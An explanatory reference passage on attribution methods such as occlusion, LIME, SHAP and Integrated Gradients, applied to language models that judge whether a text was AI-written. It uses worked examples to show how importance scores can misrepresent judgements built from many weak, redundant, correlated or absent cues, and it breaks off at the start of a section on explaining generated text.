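# Attribution methods for large generative models and judgements made from many weak cues

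## What attribution is and what a judgement from many cues is

Attribution methods are techniques for finding which parts of an input led a machine-learning model to its output. They divide the input into units, such as words or sentences, and assign each unit a number for its contribution. Researchers built the best-known methods in the 2010s for classifiers, which are models that give each of a few fixed categories a score and sort the input into one of them. Large language models, which generate text, now make the same sort of judgement on request. For example, a teacher can paste in an essay and ask whether a person or an AI wrote it.

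That question is a hard case for attribution. A cue is a property of the input that bears on a judgement. It may be a word, a passage, or something spread over the whole text, such as its rhythm. A few cues are decisive alone, such as a leftover line in which a chatbot offers further help. Most are weak cues, whose presence or absence alone barely changes the verdict. A competent judge of prose, human or machine, may draw on dozens of them. A multi-cue judgement is one that depends on many cues together. People often call such judgements holistic.

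### How well language models detect AI text

Until recently, language models could barely tell AI prose from human prose. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs showed a series of models 100 passages, half of them human, and asked for a one-word verdict on each, with written reasoning switched off wherever the model allowed it. GPT-4 got 52% right, which is about chance. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, got 71%, and by early 2026 both OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had passed 90%. The sample is small, and Pangram, which sells a detector, suggested the idea and supplied the computing credits. When the prompt included four labelled examples of each kind, GPT-4's score rose to 85%, which led n8programs to conclude that early models had mostly lacked exposure to AI prose in training.

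*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger test. The researchers gave 72 models one document at a time, with no tools or reference texts. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at telling who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o (2024) to 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). They also ran ten of the models on a full corpus of 36,427 documents, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a detector trained only for this task. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English, and Pangram flagged none. (One co-author works at Pangram.) Results are weaker on human drafts that an AI has polished, where Fable 5.2 reaches 81% on the small sample, though the benchmarks count even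 a very light edit as AI prose. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that three trained detectors missed between 10% and 18% of AI passages that imitate a real author's style.

The one-word condition in the first experiment matters for attribution because the model answers without writing out any reasoning. A model that is right nine times in ten under this condition has made the judgement internally, and there is no record of its reasons. Frontier models will list reasons if asked, but the list is also generated text and may not match what determined the verdict.

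### From a verdict to a number

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. At each point, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It writes by picking a token using these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

Some detectors use only these probabilities. *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of AI-text detection in Chinese, describes several. AI text typically has a higher likelihood under a language model than human text, which tends to have higher entropy, meaning that the next token is harder to predict. A detector can average either quantity over every token in a passage, so the result reflects the whole passage rather than any single word.

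Attribution needs one number to explain, the model score. Suppose the prompt ends in such a way that the next token will be either "AI" or "human". The natural score is then the log-odds of the two verdicts, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

$$s = \ln \frac{p(\text{AI})}{p(\text{human})}$$

If the model gives "AI" a probability of 0.90 and "human" 0.09, the ratio is 10 and the log-odds are about 2.3. Log-odds of zero mean the two answers are equally likely, and negative log-odds mean "human" is more likely.

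Log-odds suit this purpose better than the raw probability, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. A cue worth one unit of log-odds moves an even judgement from 50% to 73%, but it moves a judgement already at 99% only to 99.6%. Measured in probability, the same cue looks important in the first case and negligible in the second. Under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence also add up on the log-odds scale. The choice of score is less obvious for a model that writes several paragraphs before its verdict, but a one-token verdict is enough to show how the classical methods work.

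### Four classical methods

The simplest method, usually called occlusion, removes one unit at a time. If $N$ is the set of all units and $v(S)$ is the model score when only the units in $S$ remain in the text, the attribution of unit $i$ is the drop in score when only that unit is removed, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Researchers on image networks were doing this by 2014, covering one patch of a photograph at a time. The method takes little compute, since a text of 40 sentences needs 41 runs of the model. It does require a decision about what "missing" means, because cutting a sentence out and replacing it with a neutral one can give different numbers.

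LIME removes many units at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier from its inputs and outputs alone. The procedure starts from one text and makes a large number of altered versions, each with a random selection of words deleted. A string of ones and zeros, the mask, records which words each version keeps. The model scores every version. LIME then fits a surrogate, a simple function that imitates the model on these altered versions:

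$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the version keeps word $i$ and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the number of words, and the fitted coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. The fit gives more weight to versions close to the original text, so the surrogate has to match the model's behaviour only near that text.

Ribeiro and colleagues limited the explanation to $K$ words, because nobody can take in the full list if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction. Their algorithm picks the $K$ most useful words first and then fits coefficients for those alone. They also acknowledged that the presence or absence of parts of the input cannot explain every prediction. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" relies on a property of the whole image, which deleting patches will not reveal.

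Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of an attribution method they named SHAP. The units of the input take the place of the participants and the model score takes the place of the proceeds. The attribution of unit $i$ is

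$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in score when unit $i$ joins a set $S$ of units already present. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ if the units arrive one by one in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in score when unit $i$ arrives, over all possible orders.

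Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and several other methods share the additive form of $g$ above, and that within this family only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the attributions add up to the score, apart from the constant (local accuracy). Second, a unit absent from the input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual weighting of the altered versions violates the first or third property. Lundberg and Lee derived a different weighting that makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values exactly.

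Exact calculation takes too much computation when there are many units, because it needs the score of all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ units. The documents in the corpus of Desai and colleagues average 751 words, and the number of subsets of 751 words has 227 digits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, users estimate the values from a sample of orders or masks, or choose larger units.

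Integrated Gradients, the last of the four, deletes nothing. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when an input number changes slightly. A plain gradient can mislead, because a score may have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, though the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Their remedy is to add up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

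$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model score, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Words have no halfway point, so for text the method works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The baseline can be all zeros. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the text's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral. They require access to the model's internals, which the public does not have for closed models such as Gemini 4 Carbon.

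The designs reflect the methods' origin in classification. In LIME's equations the quantity to explain is the probability of a class, and in the original paper on Integrated Gradients it is a network output between 0 and 1. The worked examples were newsgroup posts, photographs and molecules. All four methods are still in use. *midr* (2025), which describes a software package for interpreting black-box models, calls the Python library for SHAP the most widely recognised implementation and places LIME in the same family. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) explains individual predictions by detectors built on linguistic features, so the older tools are already used on AI-text detectors, at least when the detector is a conventional classifier. The survey by Sarpong and Commey covers occlusion and Integrated Gradients alongside SHAP and LIME.

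### Three sentences by hand

Suppose a text has three sentences. Sentences A and B each contain a stock phrase common in AI prose, and C hedges a claim in a way that is slightly more common in AI prose than in human prose. The model's score is the log-odds of "AI" against "human", and a user has measured it for all eight versions of the text.

| Sentences kept | Model score |
|---|---|
| none | −1 |
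| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A, B and C | 3 |

One stock phrase raises the score by 3 and a second one adds nothing. The hedge adds 1 whatever else is present.

Removing A leaves the score at 3 because B remains, so A gets 0. B gets 0 for the same reason. Removing C, the hedge, lowers the score from 3 to 2, so C gets 1 and is the only sentence that matters by this method.

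A sentence's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three sentences can arrive. A comes before B in three of these orders and adds 3. In the other three, B is already there and A adds 0, so A's average is 1.5. B also gets 1.5 by the same reasoning, and C gets 1 because it always adds 1. This reverses the ranking from the removal scores, putting the two stock phrases ahead of the hedge. The Shapley values add up to 4, the whole difference between −1 and 3, whereas the removal scores add up to 1 and leave three quarters of that difference unexplained.

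| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one sentence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |

The last row is a LIME-style fit in which all eight versions count equally. Its coefficients match the Shapley values here, but its constant is −0.25, so it fails local accuracy by predicting a score of 3.75 for the full text, where the true score is 3. The coefficients also depend on the weighting. As the weights concentrate on versions close to the full text, the fit relies more on those with a single sentence missing, and the coefficients move towards the removal scores of 0, 0 and 1. Changing this one setting in LIME can therefore switch the result from one ranking to the other without any change to the model.

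Integrated Gradients needs a score for sentences that are only partly present. If $a$ and $b$ measure how far A and B are present, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their joint effect is $3(a + b - ab)$, the method again gives 1.5, 1.5 and 1. It does not always agree with Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which sets the result, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

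These numbers are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Removal measures what a sentence adds to the rest of the text, while a Shapley value averages what it adds to every partial text, including some that no one would write. The choice of baseline also changes the result. Sarpong and Commey take the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit because only it differs from the baseline. Such differences are common in practice. The survey reports an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

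### Three ways of combining cues

Whether the methods agree depends a good deal on how the model puts its cues together. In an additive judgement each cue adds a fixed amount to the model score, whatever the other cues are:

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

When a judgement is additive and each unit carries one cue, removal, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and an unrestricted linear surrogate all return the same value, $w_i$, as long as they use the same baseline. An additive judgement can still rest on many weak cues. For example, twenty cues that each add 0.25 to the log-odds move a judgement from 50% to 99.3% (a log-odds of 5), and removing any one of them lowers it only to 99.1%.

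*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tests AI-text detectors on Kazakh, a language that most public detectors handle badly. One detector it tests is a logistic regression that weighs 23 simple measurements of a passage, such as how much its sentences vary in length and how often punctuation occurs. It reached an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen machine text has a 97.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human one. Logistic regression adds up each cue's contribution to the log-odds, so the result shows that a sum of simple cues can separate machine text from human text well. The detector is still not a finished tool, because at a threshold that flagged 2.2% of human texts it caught only 78.8% of machine texts.

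Cues are redundant when any one, or any few, of them would be enough for the verdict. Sentences A and B in the example above are redundant, which is why removal gave each of them a score of zero.

In a configural judgement the effect of a cue depends on which other cues are present. A spelling mistake usually points to a human writer. In an essay whose paragraphs are all of one length and all end on a maxim, the same mistake might instead suggest a model under instructions to sound like a student. The measure of such dependence is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not give. For two units it is

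$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

An additive judgement has an interaction of zero for every pair. The two stock phrases have an interaction of 2 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −3, so redundancy is technically a special case of configural judgement. Redundancy has its own name because it is common and its effect on removal scores is easy to predict. When a judgement is the product of two inputs, the interaction is positive and neither input has any effect without the other.

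It is unclear which of these patterns fits a frontier model judging an essay. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* found that among smaller detectors, tree-based models, which can let the effect of one feature depend on another, were the most accurate on texts from the corpus they were trained on. But they overfitted that corpus's peculiarities, and linear models performed more consistently on other corpora. This favours combining linguistic features additively to build a robust detector. It is weak evidence about a language model, which learned the task as a by-product of training on text and can use far more cues.

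### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the output, and plausible if it convinces people. It can have either property without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which nobody would accept as reasons. Yet "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the implausible explanation had exposed a real defect in the classifier.

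With AI text, the greater danger is an explanation that sounds right but doesn't reflect what determined the model's score. People who have read about chatbots' habits expect to hear about hedging, clichés and tidy endings, so they will accept an explanation that lists these features even if removing them would not change the score.

The deletion test, one of two common measures of faithfulness, removes the units an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. A large fall counts in favour of the explanation.

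The other measure, R² on unseen masks, applies to surrogates such as LIME's. It is the share of the variation in the model score that the surrogate predicts on altered versions of the text that were not used to fit it. A value near 1 means that a sum of separate effects describes the model well around this text, and a low value means that it does not. The equal-weights surrogate for the three sentences reaches only 0.71, even on the eight versions used to fit it, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce the overlap between A and B.

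## Why importance scores can miss a judgement made from many weak cues

An attribution method can score every cue correctly and still mislead its user about how a model reached its judgement. People rarely look at all the scores, and quite different judgements can produce the same scores.

### Forty cues of equal weight

Suppose an essay contains forty cues, and each adds 0.15 to a model's log-odds of "AI" against "human". The log-odds would be −3 without any of the cues. Together they add 6, which raises the log-odds to 3, a probability of 0.953 for "AI".

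| Cues in the text | Log-odds | Probability of "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| All forty | 3 | 0.953 |
| One removed | 2.85 | 0.945 |
| Five removed | 2.25 | 0.905 |
| Twenty removed | 0 | 0.500 |
| Only five kept | −2.25 | 0.095 |
| None | −3 | 0.047 |

Because the judgement is additive, all four classical methods can correctly return 0.15 for every cue. But explanation tools usually display only the top few units, as LIME does with its limit of $K$ words, and this shortened list can mislead. The top five cues here hold 0.75 of the 6 units of log-odds, or one eighth of the evidence. A writer who sees five highlighted phrases will probably conclude that they account for the judgement, but rewriting all five lowers the probability only from 0.953 to 0.905. If the text contained only those five cues, the model would classify it as human-written with 90% confidence.

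Which five cues rank highest is also arbitrary, because all forty are equally important and small estimation errors determine their order. If each estimated score has a standard error of 0.03, the five highest will average about 0.20 and the five lowest about 0.10. A bar chart would then show some cues as twice as important as others.

The R² test from the previous section detects this mistake if the user applies it to the list that readers see. A surrogate with all forty coefficients predicts the log-odds perfectly, so its R² is 1. A surrogate limited to five cues has an R² of only 0.125 on altered versions that drop each cue with probability one half, because the other 35 cues cause seven eighths of the variation.

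*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a cue which weakly supports a category can even receive a negative score when the number being explained is the model's probability for that category. This happens because probabilities must add up to 1, so a cue's effect on one answer also depends on how much it supports the others. Suppose a model gives "AI" 50%, "AI-polished" 30% and "human" 20%. A further cue adds 0.15 to the raw score for "AI" and 0.6 to the raw score for "AI-polished". The probability of "AI" then falls to 44%, although the cue counted in its favour. A strong enough cue for "AI" would have raised its probability.

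### Three rules that give the same Shapley values

Suppose ten cues together raise a model's score from 0 to 1. They might do this under one of three rules. Under the additive rule, each cue adds 0.1. Under the second, any one cue is enough for the full score. Under the third, the score rises only when all ten are present.

| Rule | Shapley value of each cue | Drop when one cue is removed | Drop when five are removed | Score with one cue alone |
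|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Any one suffices | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All are needed | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A Shapley value averages what a cue adds over all the orders in which the ten cues can arrive, and here the values come out equal. If any one cue suffices, a cue adds 1 only when it arrives first, which happens in a tenth of the orders. If all ten are needed, a cue adds 1 only when it arrives last, which also happens in a tenth of the orders. A user who sees ten scores of 0.1 therefore can't tell whether deleting one cue would leave the model's score unchanged, lower it by a tenth or reduce it to zero.

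Removing one cue at a time distinguishes the three rules, but the resulting scores are poor measures of each cue's credit. They add up to 1, 0 and 10 under the three rules, even though the total effect is 1 in each case. When any one cue is enough, every cue scores zero, and a careless reader could conclude that the model ignored all ten.

Both failures also occur in other fields that divide credit. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026), which asks whether an AI model adds anything to its peers, uses a two-member version of the "any one suffices" rule in which each model gets a Shapley value of one half, though either could be removed without loss. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each agent in a team an identical clone, and all the removal scores fall to zero. *MinShap* (2026) describes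 a trade-off between the two approaches. Shapley values are stable when features are correlated but do not identify redundant ones. Methods that measure what a feature adds to all the others do test for redundancy, but their results can be unstable.

A linear surrogate does no better with the two extreme rules. It gives each cue a coefficient of about 0.002 under both rules if all 1,024 possible versions of the text are weighted equally. When any one cue suffices, only the version with all ten cues removed has a different score. A random sample of 500 versions has a 61% chance of missing that version, and if it does, the surrogate gives every cue a coefficient of exactly zero.

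A Shapley value of zero is also ambiguous. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature must get zero if it doesn't change the score in any combination, but a zero does not prove that the feature never matters. Suppose the spelling mistake from the previous section lowers the log-odds of "AI" by 1 in an ordinary essay and raises them by 1 in an essay with suspiciously uniform paragraphs. With only these two cues, the mistake's Shapley value is the average of −1 and 1, which is zero. But correcting the mistake in the uniform essay would lower the log-odds by 1.

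### Correlated cues and retrained models

Many cues in real prose occur together, unlike the independent cues considered so far. A text full of three-part lists, for example, may well have tidy paragraph endings too. If two cues nearly always occur together in the training data, a model can rely on either and be equally accurate. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values may therefore produce models that rely on different cues.

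Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem. It concerns features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and it shows that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- It is faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is higher.
- It is stable: it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
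- It is complete: it decides every pair, with no ties.

The proof starts with two training runs, one yielding a model that relies more on feature A and the other a model that relies more on feature B. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say A. A stable ranking must then put A first for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put B first, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that training can produce both models, which Caraker and colleagues argue is unavoidable when the features play symmetrical roles in the data and training involves chance. They also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. They use "faithful" more narrowly than the rest of this reference does, requiring a ranking to agree only with a model's attribution scores, which may be a poor guide to what determined the output.

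The effect is common in practice. On a standard breast-cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models that differed only in their random seed. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, swapped places in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order flipped more than 10% of the time. Correlation alone does not cause this. In a set of loan records, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much and the order remained stable. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate.

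Most of these experiments used decision trees on tables of numbers, and the evidence for text is more limited. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to classify the sentiment of sentences. The relative importance of neighbouring words was unstable in 14.5% of pairs, including "not" and "bad". They measured importance by attention weights, which record how much a model draws on each word when it processes the others, and they call the result preliminary. *Signal or noise?* found the same problem in neural networks that classify heart traces. Attribution maps from models trained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the models performed well.

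The theorem is about importance across retrained models. A teacher who asks why Claude Fable 5.2 judged a particular essay to be AI-written is asking about one model with fixed weights, so the ranking doesn't need to be stable under retraining and can be both faithful and complete. Caraker and colleagues say they are not criticising SHAP, which calculates Shapley values correctly for each model. But the teacher can't treat the ranking as a fact about AI prose in general, because a retrained version of the model might reach the same verdict with equal accuracy while relying mainly on other cues.

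Correlation still causes difficulties within one fixed model, because a missing cue can be defined in more than one way. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal version of Shapley values, which replaces an absent feature with reference values, from a conditional version, which averages the model's output over inputs that share the features still present. Suppose cues A and B always occur together and the model reads only A. The marginal version gives A all the credit, while the conditional version splits the credit equally, because anyone who sees B can infer that A is there. The marginal version seems better for describing the model's own calculation, but it relies on the model's output for texts in which A appears without B, which never occur in reality. The two versions agree only if the features are independent. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta,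 Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another option, which is to score correlated features, such as synonyms, as a block.

A model can also use a cue that is not itself evidence for the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews work on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the answer but help a model to cancel noise in another feature. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give importance to such variables. For example, a detector of AI text might count commas, which are more frequent in formal writing whether a human or an AI wrote it, and subtract a measure of formality to correct the count. Formality would then receive a large attribution even if human and AI texts were equally formal on average. The attribution would correctly show that the model uses formality, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that formal prose is a sign of AI.

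### What the scores allow a user to infer

Writers and auditors often want to know how the score would change if the text changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; final version 2024) proves that many attribution methods can fail to show this. Its theorems cover any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the whole change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model. Attributions from such methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves near the input.

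Suppose, for example, that a model's score depends only on the number of hedges in a text, and the baseline is a text with no hedges, which scores 0. In model P, the score rises by 0.2 per hedge up to ten hedges and falls by 0.2 for each further one, so a text with twelve hedges scores 1.6. In model Q, the score rises steadily and also reaches 1.6 at twelve. Because hedges are the only feature, completeness requires their attribution to be 1.6 in both models. But deleting one hedge raises the score to 1.8 in P and lowers it to 1.47 in Q. The attribution measures the total change from the baseline, but the user wanted to know the effect of the last hedge.

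The theorems require features that can take many values, a baseline outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, and a class of possible models rich enough to include bends like the one in P. Neural networks easily meet the last requirement. The embeddings used by Integrated Gradients take many values, as do measurements such as average sentence length. A feature that records only whether a sentence is kept or deleted has two values, so the theorems do not apply to it directly.

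They also do not rule out every way of learning about a model's behaviour. If the model is known to be linear, the attributions do determine its behaviour. Plain gradients correctly describe the effect of very small changes. A user with a specific question can answer it by running the model again, in this case on versions of the text with eleven and thirteen hedges. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than more elaborate attribution methods.

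The theorems limit what a user can conclude from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes overstate this result. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) points out that the models in the proof are complicated, and argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if the features form one correlated group.

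### Word-by-word explanations

The forty-cue example assumed that each cue sits somewhere in the text and can have its own score. In *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Bogaert and Standaert (2024) questioned whether explanations in that format can work for language models at all. They describe the format using the "word-level univariate first-order plausibility assumption", which is that readers can understand only one number per word, averaged over models if there are several.

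They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, on 10,000 French news articles, half of them reporting and half opinion. They did this 200 times with different random seeds and kept the 100 most accurate versions, whose accuracies did not differ significantly. Then they picked 20 articles on which all 100 versions agreed and used each version to score the words in each article. For each article, the signal was how much the average score varied from word to word, and the noise was how much a typical word's score varied from version to version. The ratio of signal to noise was only about 0.25, so a word's score depended more on the random seed than on the word. Averaging scores across models reduces the noise in proportion to the number of models, so it takes four models for the signal to equal the noise and forty for the signal to be ten times the noise.

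For comparison, Bogaert and Standaert trained a logistic regression on 18 linguistic features, such as the shares of adjectives and first-person pronouns. Its explanations had no such noise, because training always produced the same model, and they concentrated on fewer words. But it was right about 89% of the time, against about 96% for CamemBERT. They concluded that explaining CamemBERT as clearly might require scores for combinations of words or several scores per word. They cautioned that they had studied only one task and that their definition of signal was purely statistical.

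As Bogaert and Standaert averaged over more versions of CamemBERT, the scores spread over more words and became flatter, which is a loss of signal under that definition. But a flat map could also be accurate if the model relies a little on many words. If an explanation of the forty-cue judgement gave every cue its correct score of 0.15, and the text contained nothing else, the explanation would have a signal of zero.

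The argument dates from when researchers could retrain the model they were studying a hundred times, which nobody outside the developer can do with a frontier model. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), a fuller study of the same news task, showed readers the full range of scores for each word, which made the explanations less compact. It also added more linguistic features to the simple model, which was still less accurate than CamemBERT. According to the study, this suggests that CamemBERT uses textual features that a hand-made list probably cannot include. Caraker and colleagues' theorem later explained part of the noise in general terms, and averaging over models became a standard proposal for removing it, but neither helps with a cue that is not in any individual word.

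### Cues without a location

Two of the 18 linguistic features in the French study were of this kind: average word length and the type-token ratio, which measures how varied the vocabulary is. Bogaert and Standaert noted that their word maps could not show either one, even for the simple model, whose exact feature weights they knew. Uniform sentence length raises the same problem in AI-text detection.

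Suppose a model's log-odds of "AI" rise when sentences vary little in length, and a text has ten sentences of exactly 20 words each. Removing one sentence leaves nine that are just as uniform, so if each sentence is scored by the effect of removing it, every sentence gets zero. Shapley values would credit all ten equally, and the reader would see an evenly tinted page that doesn't show length was the reason. LIME deletes words at random. If it drops half of them, the sentences average about 10 words, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Almost none of the altered versions has uniform sentences, so LIME's surrogate model cannot assign the effect to any word.

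If one of the ten sentences is lengthened to 45 words, the standard deviation of the lengths rises from 0 to 7.5. Removing that sentence brings it back to 0, so attribution by removal would give it all the credit for making the text look human. But its wording might be irrelevant, and it stands out only because the other nine are short.

Even a correctly placed score may not show which property of the highlighted part the model used. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of a heart trace in which the map highlights the T-wave, a bump that follows each beat. The map would be the same whether the model used the wave's height, shape or timing. A highlighted sentence is ambiguous in the same way, since the model might have used its vocabulary, length, position or relation to the sentence before it.

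Missing cues are even harder to score. An essay may look like AI prose partly because it has no typing errors, digressions or personal details, but a method that scores the parts of a text can't score what isn't there. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in image classifiers. By their definition, a neuron, one of the small computing units in a network, encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this by combining a negative connection from whatever detects the concept with a positive input from elsewhere that keeps the neuron active while the concept is missing.

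In Hesse and colleagues' simplest experiment, a small network learned to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. For images without one, Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels that kept the output active, but did not show that the output depended on the absence of a green pixel. The researchers then looked for the same behaviour in networks trained on ordinary photographs. They found the image patches that most suppressed each neuron and pasted them into a corner of the photographs that activated it most. In one network, VGG19, average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, whereas random patches lowered it only to 2.68. The absence of a feature seemed especially useful for telling similar categories apart, such as two dog breeds.

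Overlooking absent cues led to errors in a test with photographs of skin lesions. Every benign lesion in the training set had a coloured patch beside it, and the network learned to rely on the patch. The usual correction penalises the network during training for any attribution of the "benign" score to the patch. The corrected network still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When the researchers put patches beside the malignant lesions instead, it classified only 17% of those lesions correctly. Also penalising attribution of the "malignant" score to the patch raised this to 43%.

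To address this, Hesse and colleagues calculate attributions for a category on inputs from other categories, where the missing concept is likely to be present. For a detector, this would mean attributing the score for "AI" on essays by people, which contain typing errors and digressions that can receive negative scores. They tested the method only on images and left language models to future work. However, a typing error in somebody else's essay may have a different effect from one in the essay under examination, so inserting an error into the examined essay and measuring the change would be more direct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar asymmetry within language models. It applied SHAP to features that a second network had extracted from a model's internal states. The attributions performed well above chance at identifying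 sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but they failed to locate deletions.

### When a short list is enough

Defenders of short explanations can reply that these explanations often predict a model's output well. *ContextCite* (2024) traces statements in a language model's answer to passages in the documents it was given. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate to versions of the documents with random deletions, but its units are passages and most of the coefficients are zero. When Llama-3-8B was tested on summarising 1,000 news articles and answering 1,000 questions, a small number of deletions was enough to learn a surrogate that predicted the model's behaviour. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same technique to individual tokens. It explains that the technique works because a language model often relies on only a few sources for a particular piece of text,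 so learning the surrogate can take fewer deletions than there are sources.

This is a good answer to the claim that a linear surrogate can never describe a language model. It also meets much of the objection from Bilodeau and colleagues, because the surrogate comes from repeated queries and the user can check it against new ones. And it applies to an additive judgement whose evidence is concentrated in a few cues. Suppose five of the forty cues add 1 each and the other 35 share the remaining 1. The total and the probability of 0.953 stay the same, but the top five now hold five sixths of the evidence. Without those five the probability falls to 0.119, and with only those five it is 0.881, so a list of them would be an excellent explanation.

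The evidence for sparsity comes from tasks where only a few sources are expected to matter, since a sentence in a summary usually restates one or two sentences of the article. An authorship verdict has no such source passage. In one analysis, *ContextCite* counts a source as relevant if removing it alone changes the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. In the original forty-cue example, removing one cue changes the probability by a factor of 1.008, so none of the forty is relevant by that standard. None of the ten cues in the "any one suffices" case would qualify either. Sparsity can help with configural judgements if the surrogate includes interactions and only a few of them matter. It cannot help with uniform sentence length or the absence of typing errors, because the surrogate can give weight only to passages or words that the method deletes.

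## Choosing what to explain when the output is generated text

Most of the examples so far explain a one-word verdict, which is close to classification because the answer depends on the probabilities of two tokens. But a model asked whether an AI wrote an essay may write several hundred words of reasoning before giving its verdict. "The output" could then mean the verdict, the reasoning or both.

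Because a generative model reads its own earlier tokens before it predicts the next one, the probability of a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each generated token is the output in one factor of this product and part of the input in every later factor. An explanation of one token can therefore attribute it to the prompt, to the model's own earlier tokens, or to both.

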